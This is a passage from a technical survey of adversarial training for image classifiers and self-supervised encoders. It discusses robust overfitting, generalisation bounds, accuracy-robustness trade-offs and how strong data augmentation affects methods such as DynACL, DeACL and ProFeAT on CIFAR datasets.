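*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes a further problem with supervised adversarial training, which it names robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off, even after the network fits its training images perfectly. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The table gives the paper's results as accuracies under PGD.

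| Dataset and attack limit | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

Stopping early prevented the fall in robust accuracy, while lowering the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the curves. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and the resulting model was only 0.2 points below the best checkpoint in the run. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES on the same architecture. TRADES itself fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Some of the apparent progress in supervised methods therefore came from the choice of when to stop.

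One-stage self-supervised training doesn't seem to have this problem. Luo and colleagues trained their one-stage method, DynACL, for up to 2,000 epochs, and its robust test accuracy kept rising. Supervised training began to overfit after about 100 epochs, and its robust test accuracy eventually fell by 12%. ACL's robust accuracy also rose throughout training, so DynACL's changing distortions can't be the only reason.

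These results are compatible with a large gap. The gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images at one point in training, whereas robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images as training continues. Suppose an encoder's robust accuracy is 45% on training images and 38% on test images after 500 epochs, then 65% and 46% after 2,000. The gap has grown from 7 points to 19, but there is no robust overfitting because robust accuracy on test images has risen.

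The two findings also come from different methods. Luo and colleagues tracked a one-stage ResNet-18 during training but reported only its test accuracy, while Zhang, Tang and Cao measured the gap of a two-stage ResNet-34 after about 100 adversarial epochs. A two-stage student might still overfit if it trained for longer, because it has one fixed target per image, much like a label, whereas a one-stage encoder is trained on new views and new negatives in every epoch.

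### Data variety and regularisation

Zhang, Tang and Cao hypothesise that the gap comes from too little variety in the training data and too little regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its training images too closely). They tested this indirectly by increasing both. On CIFAR-100, more varied distortions raised robust test accuracy by 1.4 points, and adversarial weight perturbation raised it by 1.7. Together they raised it by 2.4 points, but gaps of 17 to 18 points remained on the two datasets. Both changes helped, so the hypothesis may be partly right, but most of the gap either has other causes or needs stronger changes of the same kind.

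Rice and colleagues compared several remedies in supervised training on CIFAR-10, using a network similar to a ResNet-18. These included cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy during training (%) | Robust accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
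| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| 500,000 extra images with pseudo-labels | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Only the extra images raised the best accuracy by more than half a point. This agrees with the sample-complexity results of Schmidt and colleagues, and with BYORL's ten-point gain from extra images and a wider network. It also suggests that adding variety with new photographs helps more than distorting the same ones. The final figure for the run with extra images is an average over epochs whose results varied widely.

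Luo and colleagues point to a different data problem, which is that the encoder trains on heavily distorted images but is tested on undistorted ones. This mismatch can lower robust accuracy on new images, but it doesn't readily explain a gap measured between training and test images that are both undistorted, because both sets differ from the distorted images the encoder trained on.

DeACL became much less robust when its weight decay was either far below or far above the published value. Too little regularisation can therefore reduce robustness, but raising weight decay above the published value is unlikely to close the remaining gap.

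The gap may also be related to how flat the loss is, meaning how little it rises when the weights shift slightly. In supervised training, models with flatter losses are often more robust on new images. Luo and colleagues found that DynACL++ had a much flatter loss than ACL, but the methods differ in several other ways, so the flatness may be a by-product. Zhang, Tang and Cao deliberately flattened the loss during pretraining, but the gain was small, perhaps because much of the flattening disappeared once they attached a classifier.

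### Network capacity

Robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification, and a self-supervised encoder also has to learn its features. Zhang, Tang and Cao found signs that a ResNet-18 is too small. When they added one strongly distorted view of each image to its training on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy on the training images fell from 54.45% to 52.78%, so the network was having trouble fitting even the images it was trained on.

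Their DeACL baselines on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 45.31% with a ResNet-18 to 47.99% with a ResNet-34, then only to 48.24% with a ResNet-50, which has slightly more weights than a ResNet-34.

However, a network that is too small should do badly on both training and test images. Limited capacity can explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images is only 53%, but it would tend to narrow the gap. A larger encoder could be more robust on new images and still have a larger gap. For supervised training, Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust on test images but still lost much of that robustness by the end of training.

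### Telling images apart and telling classes apart

To test whether the mismatch between pretraining and classification matters, Luo and colleagues added a short second phase to ACL. They clustered the training images by their features, treated each cluster as a class, and trained the encoder adversarially on those classes for 25 epochs. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 37.62% to 43.24%, while clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

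This gain is in test accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the gap shrank. The cause is also uncertain. The same phase added only 1.4 points when the encoder had already trained with gradually weakening distortions, so the two changes seem largely to correct the same weakness.

Contrastive learning can confuse classes even without attacks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?*, show four random crops of one dog photograph that look like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. The loss rewards the encoder for giving all four similar features. With $M$ negatives and $K$ classes, they prove that

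$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}-\mathcal L_{\text{con}}\ \le\ \sqrt{V}+\sqrt{V^-}+O\big(M^{-1/2}\big)-\log\frac{M}{K}.$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss of a classifier that compares each image with the average features of every class, and $\mathcal L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss. $V$ measures the spread of views that kept their class around the class average. $V^-$ measures how far views that changed class are from the average of their partner's class, and it approaches zero as such views become rarer.

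Class confusion of this kind raises the error on both training and test images, so it may explain low accuracy better than it explains the gap. The mismatch could still widen the gap if a two-stage student memorises the parts of the teacher's vectors that it can't work out robustly, because what it memorises doesn't help on new images. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly.

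### What the generalisation bounds state

A generalisation bound is a proof that, with high probability, the error on new data exceeds the error on the training data by at most a stated amount. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, proved such bounds for one-stage training. In the simplest case, the training set consists of $n$ triples, each made up of an image $x$, a positive $x^+$ from the same class and a negative $x^-$. The attack replaces $x$ with the nearby image $x'$ that gives the highest loss

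$$\ell\big(f(x')\cdot f(x^+)-f(x')\cdot f(x^-)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is large if the attacked image is closer to the negative than to the positive. Let $L_{\text{con}}$ be the average of this loss over new triples, and $L_{\text{class}}$ the loss under attack of the best linear classifier on the encoder, averaged over all tasks with two classes. If $\hat f$ is the encoder with the lowest loss on the training set, then for every encoder $f$ of the permitted kind

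$$L_{\text{class}}(\hat f)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\tau}\Big(L_{\text{con}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)+G_n\Big).$$

The constant $\tau$ is the chance that two randomly drawn images share a class, which is 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. If some encoder resists the contrastive attack and $G_n$ is small, $\hat f$ supports a robust classifier. But the proof assumes that a positive pair is two different images drawn independently from one class. In practice, a pair is two views of one image, and the theorem doesn't account for this difference.

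$G_n$ is the part that allows for a difference between training and new data. It depends on the Rademacher complexity of the permitted encoders, which measures how well they could fit random labels. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) uses the same measure for supervised adversarial training.

Zou and Liu worked it out for fully connected networks. Take one with $d$ layers, $W$ weights and ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero). Let $M_l$ be the largest permitted norm of the weights in layer $l$, $m$ the number of pixel values in an image, and $r$ the largest pixel value. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, their result becomes

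$$G_n=O\bigg(K\eta\sqrt{\frac{dW}{n}}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\bigg),\qquad K=4m\,r\,(r+\varepsilon)\prod_{l=1}^{d}M_l^2 .$$

$B$ is the largest possible loss, $\eta$ is its steepest slope, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The term grows with the sizes of the network, its weights and the attack. It shrinks with the square root of the number of triples, so halving it takes four times as many triples. A second version measures the weights with a different norm and has the same general form.

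The bound is far too loose to predict a gap of 19 or 22 points. With the hinge loss, $\ell(v)=\max(0,1-v)$, the slope $\eta$ is 1 and the loss cannot exceed $1+K/2$. If the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1, $G_n$ falls below roughly that maximum only when $n>4dW$. A small network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 128 outputs has 1.9 million weights in three layers, so it would need about 23 million independent triples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

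The bound isn't a good guide to the effect of attacks either. With pixel values between 0 and 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 8/255 increases $K$ by only about 3%. In the measurements of Zhang, Tang and Cao, the attack made the gap 2.5 times as large on CIFAR-100 and more than three times as large on CIFAR-10. The difference between accuracy and loss doesn't convincingly explain such a large discrepancy.

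The formula suggests penalising large weights, and Zou and Liu tried this on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network. Under PGD with a limit of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), a light penalty raised robust accuracy from 67.67% to 69.25%, but the heaviest penalty gave no gain. With a limit of 0.02, all the penalties raised it by about 1.5 points. These results are consistent with the theory but don't show whether the penalty narrowed the gap.

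### The loss of clean accuracy

An encoder could have no train-test gap and still be less accurate on clean images than one trained without attacks. In Addepalli and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, the DeACL student was 18 points less accurate on clean images than its SimCLR teacher.

Some researchers argue that a loss like this is inherent. Two toy examples support that view, one in the TRADES paper, where labels alternate along a line, and another by Tsipras and others. In both, a permitted perturbation can change the answer of the best possible classifier, so no classifier can be optimal on both clean and attacked inputs, even with unlimited training data.

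Raghunathan and colleagues reply that such examples don't describe photographs, because an imperceptible change doesn't turn a cat into a dog. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist. They also doubt that networks are too simple to represent one, since adversarial training reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training images. They think clean accuracy falls because robust training needs more data to reach the same level.

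They demonstrate this with a problem whose correct function is a staircase. The inputs are mostly whole numbers, and the target is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus some noise. A perturbation can move an input slightly to either side, for example from 3 to 3.3, but the target stays at 3. Ordinary training on a few examples finds a straight line, which is right at every whole number and slightly wrong in between. Robust training has to fit a flat step around every example, and with few examples it produces a jagged curve that is wrong at whole numbers missing from the training data. Robust training did worse than ordinary training on unperturbed test data with 40 examples, but better with 25,000. The learning problem is convex, so the worse result with 40 examples can't be due to the optimiser getting stuck in a poor solution.

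If the staircase is flat, so the target is the same everywhere, the robust answer is also the simple one, and adversarial training helps even with few examples. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar benefit on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered the clean error. On CIFAR-10 it raised the error, but by less as the training set grew. They extrapolate that enough data would eliminate this increase. Later evidence supports this only in part, since the loss of clean accuracy has become much smaller but has not disappeared. With 500,000 extra images, the robust model of Carmon and colleagues reached 89.7% clean accuracy, but ordinary self-training on the same images reached 96.4%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 list reaches 93.6% clean accuracy.

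The argument about training accuracy doesn't apply to self-supervised encoders. Zhang, Tang and Cao measured a clean accuracy of only 60.27% on the CIFAR-100 training images. Much of the loss therefore already occurs on the training images, and better generalisation alone can't recover it. Possible reasons include limited capacity and features that separate individual images better than classes.

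Researchers have also kept trying to avoid the trade-off in supervised training. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied what they call boundary samples, training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack a tenth of the usual size. On CIFAR-10, weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed the final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. They conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary samples mostly complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything useful.

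Their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on boundary samples and adds a consistency loss. To compute this loss, RAAT attacks two distorted views of an image and blends the results. The loss trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two unattacked views, blended in the same proportions. The table shows results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that also rewards consistent predictions.

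| Method | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100: clean (%) | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 82.92 | 46.74 | 56.56 | 25.02 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 58.53 | 25.39 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 58.53 | 25.65 |

RAAT improves on standard PGD training in both measures, by up to two points. Its lead over Cons-AT is about the size of the variation between runs. With ordinary training, a network of this size would reach about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. RAAT therefore slightly improves the trade-off but leaves most of the loss in clean accuracy.

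Wang and colleagues also argue that a robust network's features should change when the input changes, as long as the predicted class stays the same. Self-supervised adversarial training has no class labels, so it can't tell harmless changes in the features from harmful ones and penalises both. If the argument is right, this penalty could be another reason self-supervised encoders lose clean accuracy.

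## Data augmentation and whether strong distortions hurt or help

Data augmentation means distorting each training image at random, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. It is the easiest way to add variety to a training set. If Zhang, Tang and Cao are right that too little variety causes part of the robust generalisation gap, stronger distortions should make encoders more robust on new images. Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Luo and colleagues blamed strong distortions when self-supervised adversarial training performed worse than supervised adversarial training, and DeACL's student lost nearly all its robustness when it trained on strongly distorted images.

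### Why contrastive learning needs strong distortions

A contrastive loss pushes different photographs apart even when they show the same class, yet the features end up grouped by class. Luo and colleagues, following earlier theoretical work, attribute this grouping to overlap between strongly distorted views.

Suppose one photograph shows a brown dog on grass and another shows a similar dog on a sofa. The whole pictures have little in common, but tight crops of the two dogs' ears may look almost the same. The encoder has to place each crop near the other views of its own photograph. Since it can hardly distinguish the two crops, both photographs end up in the same region. Many such overlaps link most of a class together. Mild distortions leave the grass or the sofa in every view, so nothing links the two photographs, and an ordinary contrastive encoder becomes much less accurate.

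Supervised adversarial training doesn't need this overlap, because the label "dog" already links the photographs. On CIFAR-10 it usually just flips images and shifts them by a few pixels. RoCL and ACL took over SimCLR's much harsher distortions. To study how much this matters, Luo and colleagues defined a strength $s$ between 0 and 1 that controls all the distortions together:

| Setting | $s=0$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=1$ |
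|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest crop, as a share of the image's area | 100% | 55% | 10% |
| Chance of changing the colours | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Largest change in brightness, contrast or saturation | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of turning the image grey | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a horizontal flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |

ACL's usual training corresponds to $s=1$. A crop covering 10% of a CIFAR image's area is about 10 by 10 pixels, which the program then enlarges to 32 by 32.

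### Two ways in which they may reduce robustness

The first problem is that the encoder trains on one kind of picture and the test uses another. Luo and colleagues measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two collections of images. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two random distorted training images, $y$ and $y'$ two random undistorted test images, and $k$ a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they differ. Then

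$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y).$$

If the collections are alike, images are as similar across them as within them, and the discrepancy is zero. On CIFAR-10, the distortions used in self-supervised training produced a discrepancy about six times as large as those used in supervised training. Adversarial perturbations alone produced a small discrepancy, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the distortions.

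A theorem in the same paper connects this distance to the test loss. It imagines an attacker who may turn a training image $x_0$ into any other image $x$ but pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of distance $c(x,x_0)$. The loss under this attack is

$$\phi_\gamma(x_0)=\max_x\big[\ell(x)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)\big].$$

If test images lie within an average distance $\rho$ of distorted training images, then with high probability

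$$\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\,\ell(x)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(x_i)+\epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as the number of training images $n$ grows. The idea behind the proof is that the attacker could turn each training image into a matching test image, at an average price of at most $\gamma\rho$. The loss on test images therefore can't exceed the attacker's best result by more than that price, apart from the error of estimating from a finite sample.

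Luo and colleagues conclude that a very large $\rho$ guarantees poor test performance, but the theorem doesn't support this because it only gives an upper limit on the test loss. A large $\rho$ makes the limit too high to be useful, and the actual loss may still be low.

Strong distortions can also make images of different classes look the same. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can make two images identical if they differ by no more than 16/255 at any pixel. Luo and colleagues distorted every CIFAR-10 training image 50 times and found the smallest difference between views of different classes. It stayed above 16/255 with the mild distortions used in supervised training but was close to zero with the strong ones. They think the likely cause is images with large areas of pure black or white. A tight crop from the black background of a cat photograph can exactly match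 one from a truck photograph, and then no encoder can tell the crops apart, even without an attack.

This measurement shows that perfect robustness on strongly distorted images is impossible, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Fifty views of 50,000 images give 2.5 million views and almost 3 trillion pairs from different classes, and a single pair of black crops is enough to bring the minimum to zero. In the work on labelling errors by Chen, Chen and colleagues, crops of one dog looked like a ship or fog, which suggests that less extreme confusions occur too. Luo and colleagues repeated both measurements on the features of a pretrained network, where stronger distortions again increased the discrepancy and brought the classes closer together.

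Lowering $s$ reduces both problems at once, so these experiments can't show which of them does more harm.

### The best fixed strength

The obvious remedy is to choose an intermediate strength. Luo and colleagues trained ACL at several fixed strengths and found that lowering $s$ from 1 made the encoder more robust but less accurate on clean images. The best compromise was about $s=0.5$, with 41.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 37.62% for standard ACL. Changing this one setting closed almost half of the gap with supervised adversarial training.

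Any fixed distortion strength is at best a compromise because strong and weak distortions serve different purposes. Strong distortions teach the encoder which photographs belong together, and weak ones train it to resist attacks on images like those in the test. The encoder can learn these at different times.

### DynACL

Dynamic adversarial contrastive learning, or DynACL, starts with strong distortions and weakens them as training goes on. At epoch $t$ of $T$, the strength is

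$$s(t)=1-\Big\lfloor\frac tK\Big\rfloor\cdot\frac KT,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down and $K$ is the number of epochs between changes. With $T=1{,}000$ and $K=50$, the strength drops by 0.05 every 50 epochs.

DynACL also changes the weights of ACL's two losses, one for clean pairs and one for attacked pairs. The new loss is

$$\mathcal L(t)=\big(1-w(t)\big)\,\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\big(1+w(t)\big)\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},\qquad w(t)=\lambda\big(1-s(t)\big),$$

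with $\lambda=2/3$. At epoch 500, $s$ is 0.5 and $w$ is $2/3\times0.5=1/3$, so the clean loss has a weight of 2/3 and the adversarial loss a weight of 4/3. If the clean loss were 0.6 and the adversarial loss 1.2, the adversarial part would make up 80% of the total, compared with 67% in ACL. The whole schedule looks like this:

| Epochs | Strength $s$ | Smallest crop | Weight on clean loss | Weight on adversarial loss |
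|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 250–299 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500–549 | 0.50 | 55% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750–799 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 96% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

By this formula the strength never quite reaches zero, but in the last 50 epochs the images are almost undistorted.

DynACL borrows two further components from BYOL, a momentum encoder and a stop-gradient. Luo and colleagues added these one at a time to show how much each contributes. All results are for linear probing of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

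| Method | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 79.32 |
| With changing distortions and loss weights | 44.92 | 75.76 |
| With stop-gradient as well | 45.02 | 75.00 |
| With momentum encoder as well (DynACL) | 45.04 | 77.41 |
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 84.35 |

DynACL gains 7.4 points of robust accuracy over ACL and loses 1.9 points of clean accuracy. The paper's main comparison attributes both changes to annealing, the gradual weakening of the distortions. The longer table shows that the two schedules account for almost all of the robustness gain but lower clean accuracy by 3.6 points, and that the momentum encoder recovers a good part of this loss. The drop in clean accuracy fits the idea of a dilemma, since an encoder that sees mild distortions for half its training is trained less on grouping images by class.

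Most of the improvement comes from the distortions, and less from the loss weights. Luo and colleagues tested the loss weights on DynACL++, which adds a short phase of training on cluster labels. With the weights fixed at 1, robust accuracy was 44.81% and clean accuracy 77.83%. With $\lambda=2/3$, which gives the adversarial loss more weight, they were 46.46% and 79.81%. One possible reason that clean accuracy also improves is that the user keeps only the normalisation layers of the attacked stream, so the shared parameters work better in the final encoder if they adapt more to that stream.

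The details of the schedule matter little. Changing the strength every epoch instead of every 50 lowered DynACL++'s robust accuracy to 45.77%. In another run, the strength stopped falling at 0.3, where a crop can still remove 27% of the image, and robust accuracy was 45.89%. Making the training images match the test images almost exactly by the end of training therefore adds only about half a point. The larger benefit probably comes from no longer using the harshest distortions.

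On CIFAR-100, DynACL raised ACL's robust accuracy from 15.68% to 19.25% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On STL-10, robust accuracy rose from 33.24% to 46.59%. Adversarial full fine-tuning reduced DynACL's advantage on CIFAR-10 to about one point (50.54% against 49.46%), as it did for DeACL. The schedule adds no training time, and DynACL trained in 29.4 hours, about three hours less than ACL, because the stop-gradient saves some computation.

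### Weak distortions for DeACL's student

In two-stage training, the teacher learns from strongly distorted images which photographs belong together, and the student learns this from the teacher's feature vectors. The student therefore doesn't need strong distortions and can train on mild ones throughout, without a schedule.

DeACL does this, training its student with only flips and small shifts. Zhang and colleagues tested the alternative by applying heavy crops, colour changes, blur and solarisation (which inverts the brighter pixels) to the student's clean images, its attacked images or both. The results are again for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

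| Clean images | Attacked images | AutoAttack (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 45.31 | 80.17 |
| Strong | Weak | 34.47 | 74.85 |
| Weak | Strong | 7.62 | 79.93 |
| Strong | Strong | 6.93 | 48.12 |

Robustness almost disappeared whenever the attacked images were strongly distorted. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvCL, which normally attacks the undistorted image, also performed much worse when it attacked strongly distorted images.

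The mismatch between training and test images can't fully explain results as low as 7%, because ACL trains entirely on strongly distorted images, including the attacked ones, and still reaches about 38%. DeACL's smoothness term, which pulls the features of the attacked image towards those of the clean one, may be one reason for the difference. If the attacked image is a heavy crop and the clean one is nearly the whole photograph, the term compares two quite different pictures, and the student has to learn resistance to cropping and to attacks from the same comparison. This problem doesn't obviously arise when both images are strongly distorted, unless the program distorts them separately. Unlike DeACL, ACL also has separate normalisation layers for attacked images, and it doesn't use blur or solarisation.

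### AutoAugment for ProFeAT's student

ProFeAT becomes more robust when its student is trained on strongly distorted images. Addepalli and colleagues accept that such distortions have usually harmed adversarial training, because they make the training images less like the test images and an already difficult task harder. But they argue that a self-supervised student benefits more from varied images, since its teacher's goal doesn't match the final classification task. They therefore distort the student's images strongly and the teacher's only weakly, so that the student trains on more varied attacks while the teacher still provides a reliable target.

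One experiment tested whether strong distortions make the attacks more varied by running five-step PGD on a supervised TRADES classifier several times per image, with a newly distorted copy each time. Robust accuracy fell further over the repeated attempts when the distortions were strong, so the attacks found a wider range of weaknesses.

Weak distortion here means padding the image and cropping it back to size, which shifts it by a few pixels. Strong distortion means applying AutoAugment, a set of ready-made combinations of operations such as rotation and colour changes, followed by the same shift. Addepalli and colleagues tried both on both networks, using a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100. The robust accuracies were measured against the GAMA attack.

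| Teacher's images | Student's images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 56.57 | 25.29 |
| Strong | Weak | 57.28 | 26.14 |
| Strong | Strong, same copy | 60.76 | 27.21 |
| Strong | Strong, separate copies | 59.51 | 28.15 |
| Weak | Strong (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |

When the teacher saw weakly distorted images, strongly distorting the student's images raised its accuracy by 4.5 points on clean images and 2.1 points under attack. The strength of the teacher's distortions mattered much less. Showing the teacher the same strongly distorted copy as the student lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.2 points, differences too small to show that the teacher needs weak distortions. The student was most robust when it and the teacher saw separate strongly distorted copies, but it was then 1.5 points less accurate on clean images than ProFeAT's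 student.

These results also weaken one possible explanation for DeACL's failure, which is that the student has to match a teacher given a differently distorted copy of the image. ProFeAT's student performs well under that condition. But ProFeAT's smoothness term presumably still compares an attacked image with its own clean version, so a mismatch in that term could be harmful.

The gain doesn't depend on ProFeAT's projector either, since AutoAugment also made plain DeACL more robust on this network.

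### Diverse augmented queries

Zhang, Tang and Cao similarly suggest that the teacher already generalises well to unfamiliar images because it was trained on strongly distorted ones, and that the student loses this ability during adversarial training. To preserve it, they give the teacher a wide range of distorted images and train the student to match its outputs. They call these images queries because each one reveals more of what the teacher has learned.

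One objection to AutoAugment is that it depends on labels. A search program chose its combinations of operations by training classifiers with many candidates and keeping those with the highest validation accuracy. The same objection applies to RandAugment, a simpler method whose settings also come from a search. ProFeAT doesn't run a search itself, but it uses the result of one, so its training isn't strictly free of labels. Probably little label information reaches the encoder this way, since AutoAugment specifies only which operations to use, how often and how strongly.

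Zhang, Tang and Cao use TrivialAugment instead, which picks an operation and its strength at random for each image. It needs no search and works the same way on every dataset.

Each training image then produces four inputs for the student:

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic distortions (random crop and flip) | clean, weak | attacked, weak |
| Basic distortions plus TrivialAugment | clean, strong | attacked, strong |

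The student has four sets of batch normalisation layers, one for each kind of input, and all inputs share the other weights. ACL used two sets, one for clean images and one for attacked images, while Zhang and colleagues found separate sets unnecessary in DeACL. The frozen teacher has one set and receives no attacked images.

With $x_a$ for the image under distortion type $a$ (weak or strong), and $f_{a,\text{clean}}$ and $f_{a,\text{adv}}$ for the student with the matching normalisation layers, the loss is

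$$\mathcal L=\sum_{a}\Big[d\big(f_{a,\text{clean}}(x_a),\,t(x_a)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f_{a,\text{adv}}(x_a+\delta_a),\,f_{a,\text{clean}}(x_a)\big)\Big],$$

with $\lambda=2$. This is DeACL's loss, computed once for each distortion type and added up. The attack $\delta_a$ again moves the student's features away from the teacher's. Teacher and student see the same distorted picture, so the student doesn't have to recognise a distorted dog by its resemblance to an undistorted one. It only has to give the features that the teacher gives for that picture.

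A made-up example shows why separate normalisation might help. Suppose one channel of the network has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on weakly distorted images, and a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 on strongly distorted ones. If a single set of layers pools both kinds equally, it estimates a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A typical weakly distorted image is then normalised to (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.83, or about 0.5, instead of 0. The same error affects every test image, because test images look much more like the weakly distorted ones.

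Once training ends, Zhang, Tang and Cao keep only the layers for attacked, weakly distorted images, so the final encoder is the same size and speed as an ordinary one. The strongly distorted images affect it only through the weights that all four inputs share.

They tested the method with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, using linear probing and 20-step PGD:

| Student's training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
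|---|---|---|
| Weak distortions only (DeACL's loss) | 51.44 | 30.68 |
| Weak and strong, shared normalisation | 52.27 | 31.56 |
| Weak and strong, separate normalisation | 52.67 | 32.11 |

Strong distortions thus helped even when all the inputs shared one set of normalisation layers, which achieved about two-thirds of the total gain. Separate layers added 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.55 points of robust accuracy. Each figure is an average of five runs, but single runs varied by up to 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.35 in robust accuracy, so the evidence that every kind of input needs its own layers is fairly weak.

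Some of the gain from strong distortions could also come from extra computation. The student processes twice as many images per update as the baseline, with two attacks instead of one, and the comparison has no version with a second weakly distorted copy. The improvement is also small and may not hold under AutoAttack, because PGD overstates the robustness of encoders trained with DeACL's loss.

### Indirect evidence from 2025 and 2026

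Fang and colleagues' 3SAT method fits Luo and colleagues' diagnosis, because its encoder learns to group images using distorted views but learns robustness on undistorted ones. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.7 points higher than DynACL's with the same kind of network, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much using separate views contributes.

Supervised training offers a more direct comparison of distortions. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) tested RandAugment and AutoAugment with a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy of one existing method, RoBal, at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

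| Distortions | Best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal's usual distortions | 16.78 | 14.73 | 2.05 |
| RandAugment | 17.02 | 16.05 | 0.97 |
| AutoAugment | 17.05 | 16.30 | 0.75 |

Strong distortions improved the best checkpoint by less than 0.3 points but more than halved the drop in robustness that followed. In this experiment, they mainly reduced robust overfitting. If the same is true of self-supervised training, they should help a two-stage student, which could overfit to its fixed targets, more than a one-stage encoder, which doesn't seem to overfit. This explanation is speculative because nobody has shown that a DeACL student overfits in its usual 100 epochs.

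Luo and colleagues also found that SimCLR's distortions reduced performance in supervised adversarial training. AutoAugment slightly improved robust accuracy in the 2025 experiment, so the effect of strong distortions in supervised training may depend on their kind. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAugment's results were less favourable in earlier supervised work.

Distortions also have a small effect on encoders that never train against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compared ordinary BYOL encoders trained with the full set of distortions and with reduced sets. Attacks designed for each image worked about equally well on all of them. Against universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, the encoder trained with the full set did seven to nine points better. The paper describes this as a hint that needs more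 controlled experiments.

Taking more crops of each image can also add variety. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) adds adversarial training to SimCLR and to EMP-SSL, a method that cuts each image into many crops and combines their features. The attack perturbs each crop separately. Without adversarial training, EMP-SSL's many crops gave no protection, and both methods were vulnerable to attacks.

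For supervised training, new images add much more variety than distorted copies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a WideResNet-28-10 on labelled CIFAR-10 data plus images generated by a diffusion model, and reports 67.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a training signal from the diffusion model's features raises this to 67.86%. Without generated images, the self-supervised ProFeAT and the supervised TRADES both reached about 52% on a slightly larger network, so labels explain little of the difference.

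### How far the results conflict

Zhang, Tang and Cao present their work as a challenge to the earlier conclusion that strong distortions harm robustness. The experiments behind the two positions differ in so many ways that both can be right:

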